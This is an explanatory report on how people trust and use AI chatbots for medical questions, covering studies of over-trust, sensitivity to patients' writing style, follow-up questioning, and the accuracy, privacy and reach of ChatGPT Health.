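Readers who can't judge an answer may still trust it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had an LLM answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the LLM's answers, and the researchers classed 44% as low-accuracy. About 300 lay people then took part in three experiments.

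In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, as expected by chance. They were nearly as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, participants rated answers without knowing the source. They found the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were about equally inclined to follow either.

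This is good evidence that lay readers can't recognize inaccurate answers, but it doesn't show that they would accept any answer. An answer counted as "low-accuracy" if most of the physicians marked it "maybe" or worse, so the label includes some answers that no physician thought were wrong. The comparison also favored the AI, because the doctors' replies were short, averaging 47 words, and some of those shown in the paper contain typing errors and incomplete sentences. A patient might well trust a polished AI answer less than a careful letter from their own doctor.

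Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a more recent experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with the help of an AI. When an LLM explained the AI's reasoning, lay people's accuracy rose by about 13% if the AI was right and fell by about 21% if it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, although they too deferred to it more if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

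If the two percentages are measured in the same way, such explanations help lay people on average when 13 × p is greater than 21 × (1 − p), where p is the share of cases the AI gets right. That happens when p exceeds about 62%. An AI that is right 95% of the time would therefore help lay people a good deal overall, but its explanations would also make its remaining mistakes more convincing.

People trusted wrong answers in Shekar's experiments, and some Oxford participants ignored right ones. The settings differed, since Shekar's participants judged one answer at a time, while Oxford's often had to pick from several suggestions. But in both cases, people's trust had little to do with whether the answer was correct.

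### How a patient's writing changes the advice

The Oxford headache messages differed in medical content as well as style. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to change only the style. They took questions from a patient forum and fictional messages from cancer patients, and altered them in nine ways. For instance, software added typing errors or extra spaces, and an LLM rewrote messages to sound uncertain or more "colorful", meaning dramatic or informal. Four models, including GPT-4, answered the original and altered versions. The researchers recorded whether each answer recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or having a test or referral.

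An LLM's advice varies somewhat even when the message stays the same, so Gourabathina and colleagues measured that variation and subtracted it. The table shows the remainder, in percentage points, for advice about managing at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic or informal wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
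| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The last column covers only messages for which the researchers had a clinician's answer, so it can be higher than the column before it.

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that the models suggested managing at home 7 to 9 percent more often, but that range covers advice that changed in either direction. The shift towards less care was smaller, and for typing errors it was not statistically significant, although wrong advice to stay at home did increase significantly. Women were more likely than men to be wrongly told not to see a clinician. In a separate test on written cases and simulated consultations, typing errors lowered the models' diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points.

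People with low literacy are likely to write in ways that trigger these effects. The researchers chose typing errors and extra spaces to imitate patients with limited English proficiency or little experience with technology. People with limited health literacy may also misspell medical words, use slang for body parts and sound unsure of what they are describing. If a chatbot gives worse advice in response, the patients who most need help get the least reliable advice, which widens the gap between patients. A plain-language letter from a hospital avoids this problem because its content does not depend on how well the patient writes.

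The evidence for this is indirect, since no patients with low literacy took part, and inserted typing errors only crudely imitate how someone writes in a second language. The effect may be weaker when patients ask about their records, because a clinician wrote the pasted letter and the patient writes only the question. But a badly phrased question could still change what the model picks out of a well-written letter.

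In a follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and five models make the same three decisions. On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Its accuracy fell by 10 points when the wording was dramatic or informal.

The rewriting might have changed the medical facts, so the researchers looked only at cases in which most physicians gave the same advice for both versions. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed in these cases, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and that of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model, fell by 13.

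In this study the models mostly leaned towards unnecessary care, whereas in the 2025 study the altered messages had pushed them towards too little. Advice changed with the patient's style in both studies, but the direction seems to depend on the models and cases. Unnecessary visits are usually safer than missed ones, but they cost money, so patients without insurance may ignore the advice.

### Assistants that ask questions back

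Newer models have replaced all three that the Oxford trial tested. OpenAI told the New York Times that its current models answer health questions much better than GPT-4o did and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Better questions from the models might have helped the Oxford participants name conditions, but more medical knowledge could not have helped much, because the models working alone already named them correctly about 95% of the time.

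Google's *SymptomAI* study (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of an assistant. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving their final list of possible diagnoses, using either the standard questions that doctors learn or questions the model chose.

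The versions that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead the conversation. Among participants who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the assistant's five suggestions included the correct diagnosis 78% of the time with standard questions and 72% with the model's own, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the participants were people with real symptoms, this is stronger evidence than a scripted test. It suggests that an assistant can recover much of what users leave out.

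However, Breda and colleagues scored the assistant's list of five possible diagnoses, not what users concluded from it. Participants in the Oxford trial had trouble using this sort of mixed answer. The study therefore shows that questions help users get more of the relevant information to the model, but not whether they help users draw the right conclusions from its answer.

Users seem to like being asked questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), another Google study, an ordinary assistant asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies, compared with 4.2% for a version designed to seek context. People who tried both on their own health questions were more satisfied with the version that sought context. Satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, but people would soon stop using an assistant whose questions annoyed them.

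Newer chatbots ask more questions than GPT-4o did, but they still tend to give advice first. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 with four cases that each began with a vague, misspelled message, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". That patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin, so the real danger was ketoacidosis, which most of the physicians in the simulation of AI-drafted replies had also missed.

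In 9 of 12 conversations, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. In the vomiting case, none of the three models asked about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply. A patient too ill to read a long message could have stopped reading at the advice about toast and bananas.

The researchers then added a short general instruction to ask, before giving any advice, the questions whose answers were most likely to change how urgent the case seemed. With this instruction, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice. But the models did not always ask the right questions, as only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines straight away. With or without the instruction, the models nearly always corrected a dangerous plan, such as sleeping off the vomiting, once the patient mentioned it.

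Four cases, each run once, are too few to show how often this happens, and the patients were scripted or simulated. The format of a test can also change its result, as *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues about the failures reported for ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for personal health records. That paper tested several models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

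A patient could type an instruction like Hua's, but the people who would benefit most are the least likely to know to do this. It would help more if the company or hospital that runs the assistant built the instruction in. For records, the most useful questions for the assistant to ask might be whether the patient has pasted in the whole letter and whether anything has changed since the doctor wrote it.

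To find out whether people using such an assistant would reach better conclusions than Oxford's participants, researchers would need to test the people as well as the model. According to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*, the Oxford team plans to run a similar study in other countries and languages, and to repeat it over time.

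## ChatGPT Health: personal records in a consumer chatbot

Many participants in the Oxford trial left out facts that the chatbot needed. A chatbot connected to the patient's medical record can look up some of those facts. OpenAI launched such a product, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026, and in July began offering it to adults across the US under the name Health in ChatGPT. Researchers who tested its advice on how urgently to seek care found that it missed some emergencies. Nobody appears to have published a test of how well it explains people's own records.

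### From a waiting list to a US release

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the product opened on 7 January to a small group from a waiting list. They could connect records from US health care providers through the company b.well, along with Apple Health (the iPhone's store of health and fitness data) and apps such as MyFitnessPal. ChatGPT kept health conversations in a separate space. OpenAI suggested that users ask how their cholesterol was changing or request a summary of recent blood tests before an appointment. It described the product as supporting medical care and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", wording that can affect whether regulators treat software as a medical device.

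OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the wider release on 23 July, for logged-in US users aged 18 and over, including free users. They can connect Apple Health and records from supported hospital systems, One Medical (a chain of clinics) and Function Health (a laboratory testing company). The main change was that ChatGPT could now use connected information in any conversation, with the user's permission. For example, it can consider a food allergy when someone asks for a restaurant recommendation. During the trial period, more than 70% of health-related conversations had taken place outside the dedicated health space.

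OpenAI reported in January that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, and in July that over 300 million do. These figures cover all health questions, and OpenAI did not say how many people had connected a medical record.

Anthropic released a rival, Claude for Healthcare, a few days after ChatGPT Health. Paying users could import data from Apple Health or its Android equivalent. ChatGPT has the larger audience, though. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports that 84% of US consumers who use AI for health information use ChatGPT and 49% use Google's Gemini.

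### How a chatbot answers from a record

OpenAI did not explain in either announcement how ChatGPT picks out the relevant parts of a record. The workings of LLMonFHIR, an iPhone app from Stanford University, are public. *LLM on FHIR* (Schmiedmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version that used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The FHIR in the app's name stands for Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources, a standard format for exchanging medical records. FHIR stores each medicine, diagnosis or test result as a separate entry with labelled fields, so software can tell a dose from a date.

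Suppose a patient asks what their recent blood results mean. The app then works as follows:

1. Apple Health fetches the patient's entries from each connected hospital, and LLMonFHIR filters them. It keeps active outpatient medicines and only the most recent result of each test.
2. The model receives some basic facts about the patient and a list of the remaining entries. The list gives the type, name and date of each entry but not its contents.
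3. The model requests the entries that seem relevant.
4. An LLM summarises each requested entry in fewer than 100 words.
5. The model reads the summaries and writes an answer, ideally at a fifth-grade reading level.

Each step can lose information. Records from a hospital that the patient hasn't connected are missing. Because the filter keeps only the latest result, the model can't detect that a liver enzyme has doubled within the normal range. A medicine that the patient stopped taking months ago still passes the filter if nobody marked it as stopped. The model can also overlook an entry with an uninformative name, or request the wrong entry and explain it correctly.

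Four Stanford doctors tested the app on six computer-generated patients. They asked each of seven questions four times per patient, for a total of 168 answers. The answers about medicines were generally good, although some lacked doses and one linked a patient's insulin to prediabetes when the record listed type 2 diabetes. Summaries of patients' medical conditions were less reliable. An estimated 20% left out at least one condition, and the omissions followed no consistent pattern, so a patient who asked twice could get two different incomplete lists. Some summaries listed education or refugee status as a medical condition.

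The app did worst on the question about laboratory results, often because the model never requested them. This failure recurred in the team's 2025 evaluation. The doctors saw no obvious fabrications, but computer-generated records are probably tidier than real ones, which contain more duplicates and contradictions.

### Google's test on real records

Newer models can read a long record all at once, so they no longer have to choose entries by name. Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash in *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*. They matched 2,257 health questions with 1,945 real, de-identified US records. The questions came from web searches, typical chatbot conversations and patients' calls to their clinics.

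Gemini answered each question once without the record, once with a short summary of the patient's details, conditions and medicines, and once with the full clinical notes, which averaged nearly 13,000 words. Clinicians rated a subset of 95, and automated raters scored everything. The helpfulness scale ran from −1 to 1.

| | No record | Short summary | Full notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, clinicians' ratings | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
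| Helpfulness, automated ratings of the same subset | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Answers flagged by software for errors about time | – | 2.8% | 5.7% |

Gemini's answers were clearly more helpful when it had the patient's record. For example, when asked about the significance of a fast heartbeat, it gave a general explanation without the record, but with it could point out that this patient's fast heartbeat was persistent and might be connected with her other symptoms. Clinicians found no significant improvement in accuracy or safety, but most answers already scored well on both.

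The full notes were no more helpful than the short summary, according to the clinicians' ratings, so a patient who types in their age, conditions and medicines might get most of the benefit without sharing the whole record. This won't work for every question. In one case, Gemini was asked for mammogram results that the record did not contain. It identified the gap when it had the full notes but invented results when it had only the summary.

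Full notes also led to errors because they contain years of outdated facts. Gemini sometimes treated discontinued medicines as current or used old test results instead of the latest ones. For a question about care after a skin biopsy, it relied on a biopsy from three years earlier. If 5.7% of answers contain an error about time and the errors are independent, a person who asks 20 questions has about a 69% chance of getting at least one such error (1 − 0.943²⁰ ≈ 0.69). However, software identified the errors behind the 5.7% figure, and some of the answers it flagged may have been acceptable.

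Sayres and colleagues then had a second AI agent revise the flagged answers, and the errors about time fell by 98%. The same automated rater that flagged the answers also judged the revisions, so some of the drop may come from revisions that satisfied the rater without being correct. Google was also testing its own model. The study is good evidence that a record makes answers more relevant, but no patients read the answers, so it can't show whether they help patients understand their records.

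### One columnist's heart grades

In *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a columnist described trying ChatGPT Health soon after its launch. The columnist asked it to grade their heart health from ten years of watch data, and it gave an F. The columnist's doctor disagreed and considered the risk of a heart attack very low. The grade rose to D after the columnist connected medical records, and it varied between F and B when they repeated the question.

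ChatGPT had relied heavily on the watch's estimate of aerobic fitness, which independent researchers have found to be 13% too low on average. It sometimes failed to use recent blood tests that it could access, and it did not retain the columnist's age and gender. Claude's grades also varied, but only between C and B−. OpenAI told the columnist that it could not reproduce the wide swings and was working to make answers more stable.

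This was one person using an early version, and a letter grade for heart health has no agreed meaning. But the ignored blood tests resemble a problem with LLMonFHIR, which also failed to read some results. Someone who asked only once would have no reason to suspect that the next answer might be two or three grades better.

### Mount Sinai's test of urgency advice

The largest independent evaluation of ChatGPT Health, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), tested its advice on how soon a person should seek care. The researchers ran the test at Mount Sinai in New York between 9 and 11 January, days after the launch. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and one that added findings such as blood results. They did not connect any patient's record.

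For each of the 60 versions, the researchers varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as poor insurance, and whether a friend or relative had offered false reassurance or alarm. This produced 960 answers. ChatGPT had to choose one of four urgency levels. Three physicians had already used clinical guidelines to determine the correct level. In half of the versions, only one level was acceptable.

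| Correct advice | Answers | ChatGPT Health correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% |

In the emergencies, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 answers (52%). This figure, which news reports focused on, comes from only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 128 answers. Including these answers lowers the error rate to 17% (33 of 192). Neither percentage is an estimate of how many real emergencies ChatGPT Health misses, because the researchers chose which illnesses to test.

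The wording of the asthma answers is more revealing than the percentage. ChatGPT correctly explained that the patient's rising carbon dioxide was an early sign of inadequate breathing, but then discounted the sign and argued for waiting because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

The versions with test results are the most relevant to a chatbot that reads records. For patients who could safely stay at home, adding results raised the share of correct answers from about 5% to 66%, because a negative throat swab, for instance, made a bacterial infection less likely. For ketoacidosis, adding results made the answers worse. All 16 answers based on symptoms alone were correct, but 5 of the 16 based on symptoms and blood results were not urgent enough. Some of those answers described individual results as reassuring.

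Normal blood results also affected whether ChatGPT displayed a crisis line, although they are irrelevant to suicide risk. When a 27-year-old reported thoughts of taking an overdose, ChatGPT displayed a banner with the crisis line in all 16 conversations without blood results and in none of the 16 with normal results. Most medical records contain many normal results, so this problem is worth testing with connected records.

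OpenAI's spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". This is a fair description of the method, since the prompt required a single letter from A to D and did not let ChatGPT ask questions. But ordinary conversation would not necessarily have produced better advice.

Researchers in Australia examined that possibility in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They used Mount Sinai's cases but tested six other models because they didn't have access to ChatGPT Health. In the emergency cases, the models' advice was not urgent enough in 17% of answers with the original format, compared with 50% when patients described the same cases in everyday language and the models replied freely.

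The scoring partly explains that rise. All the free replies counted as errors recommended care the same day, which fell between two of the four levels. Many also told the patient to check for particular signs and get help sooner if they had them. This is better advice than waiting two days, but someone who has used a rescue inhaler four times without relief should not wait for an appointment later that day. The format clearly changes the measured error rate, so no single percentage from these tests is a stable property of a model.

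Newer models may perform better. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.5 Instant had become better at recognising when people need urgent care. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk breathing cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The difference between the 52% in Mount Sinai's study and the 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 does not measure progress, because the two studies used different cases.

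### Privacy once the record leaves the hospital

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to health care providers, insurers and companies that handle data on their behalf. An app a patient chooses for personal use is generally none of these. When a hospital sends a record to ChatGPT at the patient's request, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but not the one OpenAI receives. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI does not describe ChatGPT Health as HIPAA compliant.

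Some legal protection remains. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises. Its rules also require many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users about data breaches, and a few states, such as Washington, have their own health data laws. But the company's policy largely determines how the record is handled from day to day.

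OpenAI promises not to use connected records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or target advertisements. By default, ChatGPT asks before it uses connected information in an answer. When a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days. Anything ChatGPT has already repeated in a conversation stays there until the user deletes the conversation. ChatGPT can also form lasting memories from health conversations, though not directly from the records. Someone who wants to remove a diagnosis may therefore have to check the connected source, past conversations and saved memories.

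Company policies can also change quickly. In January, OpenAI said that health information would "never flow back" into a user's other chats. By July it could, with the user's permission, and users could permanently turn off the permission prompts. This is convenient and still leaves the decision to users, but early users accepted a different arrangement.

Patients who paste a hospital letter into an ordinary chat without connecting anything get less protection. Whether their conversations can be used to train models depends on a general setting they may never have checked. In a survey by KFF (2026), a health research organisation, 13% of US adults said they had put personal medical information, such as test results or doctor's notes, into an AI tool. Of those, 65% were concerned about the privacy of that information.

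### Who can connect a record

Patients normally connect a record by signing in to their portal account, so the product misses the same people that portals do. In 2024, 77% of people in a national survey had been offered online access to their records and 65% had used it in the past year, according to ASTP, the US health department's technology policy office. 16% had no portal account. Only 7% used an app to combine records from different portals, which is close to what ChatGPT now offers.

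Whether patients can connect their records to ChatGPT Health also depends on their hospital. ASTP (2025) reports that 81% of hospitals let patients access their records through apps that meet a common technical standard, and that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to do so. A patient at one of these hospitals may have a portal account but be unable to connect it.

People with less education are much less likely to have opened their records. In *Satisfaction With Internet Access, Cancer Information-Seeking, and Digital Health Technology*, which uses national data from 2022, the odds for people without a high school diploma were about one-sixth of those for people with a postgraduate degree. The margin of error is wide, but even at its upper end the odds are lower for people without a diploma. People who were dissatisfied with their home internet had about half the odds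 of those who were satisfied.

The evidence on age is less consistent. The same analysis found no clear difference between age groups after adjusting for education and internet access. But *Assessing the Effects of eHealth Literacy and the Area Deprivation Index* found that, among 287 orthopaedic patients, those who reported trouble with their portal had a median age of 57, compared with 43 for the rest, and were more likely to have incomes of $30,000 or less. Age may affect how easily people use a portal more than whether they ever log in.

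ChatGPT can explain a medical record in Vietnamese, but a patient who can't get through a hospital portal's English login page has no record to connect. In *Language Barriers and Access to Hospital Patient Portals in the US*, Chen, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) checked the portals of 511 hospitals in counties where many people have limited English proficiency. The login page was in English only at 29.4% of the hospitals, and in English and Spanish only at another 59.7%. Only 4.7% offered it in the county's most common language other than English and Spanish.

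### Who asks a chatbot

People use AI for health more evenly across income and education groups. In May 2026, 29% of US adults told KFF (2026) that they used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. The share was about three in ten across these groups, but KFF also describes use as more common among people with higher incomes or more education, so there is probably a modest difference. Adults under 50 use AI for health more than older adults do. KFF interviewed people only in English and Spanish, so its polls exclude those who speak neither.

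Some people turn to AI because they can't get care. In KFF's earlier survey, 32% of adults had used AI for health in the past year. Of these users, 18% said a major reason was not having a regular provider or not being able to get an appointment, and 19% cited the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. Each group amounts to about 6% of all adults. 38% of users under 30 cited the lack of a provider or appointment, and 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000 cited cost.

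Free access to a chatbot helps these people because they can photograph a discharge letter and ask about it in their own language, at any hour, without a portal account.

But people without a regular doctor gain least from connecting their medical records, the feature that distinguishes ChatGPT Health from an ordinary chatbot. In 2024, 68% of people had a portal with a primary care office, the most common kind, while 22% had one with a hospital. Someone with no regular doctor may have only the record of one emergency visit to connect, with no earlier results for comparison.

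Mistakes also do more harm to people without a doctor. At Mount Sinai, ChatGPT Health told 65% of the patients who needed only rest at home to get medical attention, usually a scheduled visit. An unnecessary visit takes up an insured patient's afternoon, but it may also leave an uninsured patient with a bill they can't pay. When the advice is not urgent enough, people without a doctor have no clinician who knows them and might notice the mistake.

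In July, free users also had a less capable model, GPT-5.5 Instant, while paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model for health. The difference may be small for simple questions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant had performed about as well on the company's hardest health tests as its best models at the time.

Users of ChatGPT Health have to open a portal account, connect it, grant permission and think of a question, whereas Duke's patients received their rewritten notes from the researchers. Hospitals could help with the portal account by having clinicians encourage patients to use it. Among people offered online access, 87% of those whose clinicians encouraged them had used it, compared with 57% of the others. Some of that difference is probably because clinicians encourage the patients who seem likely to log in anyway.
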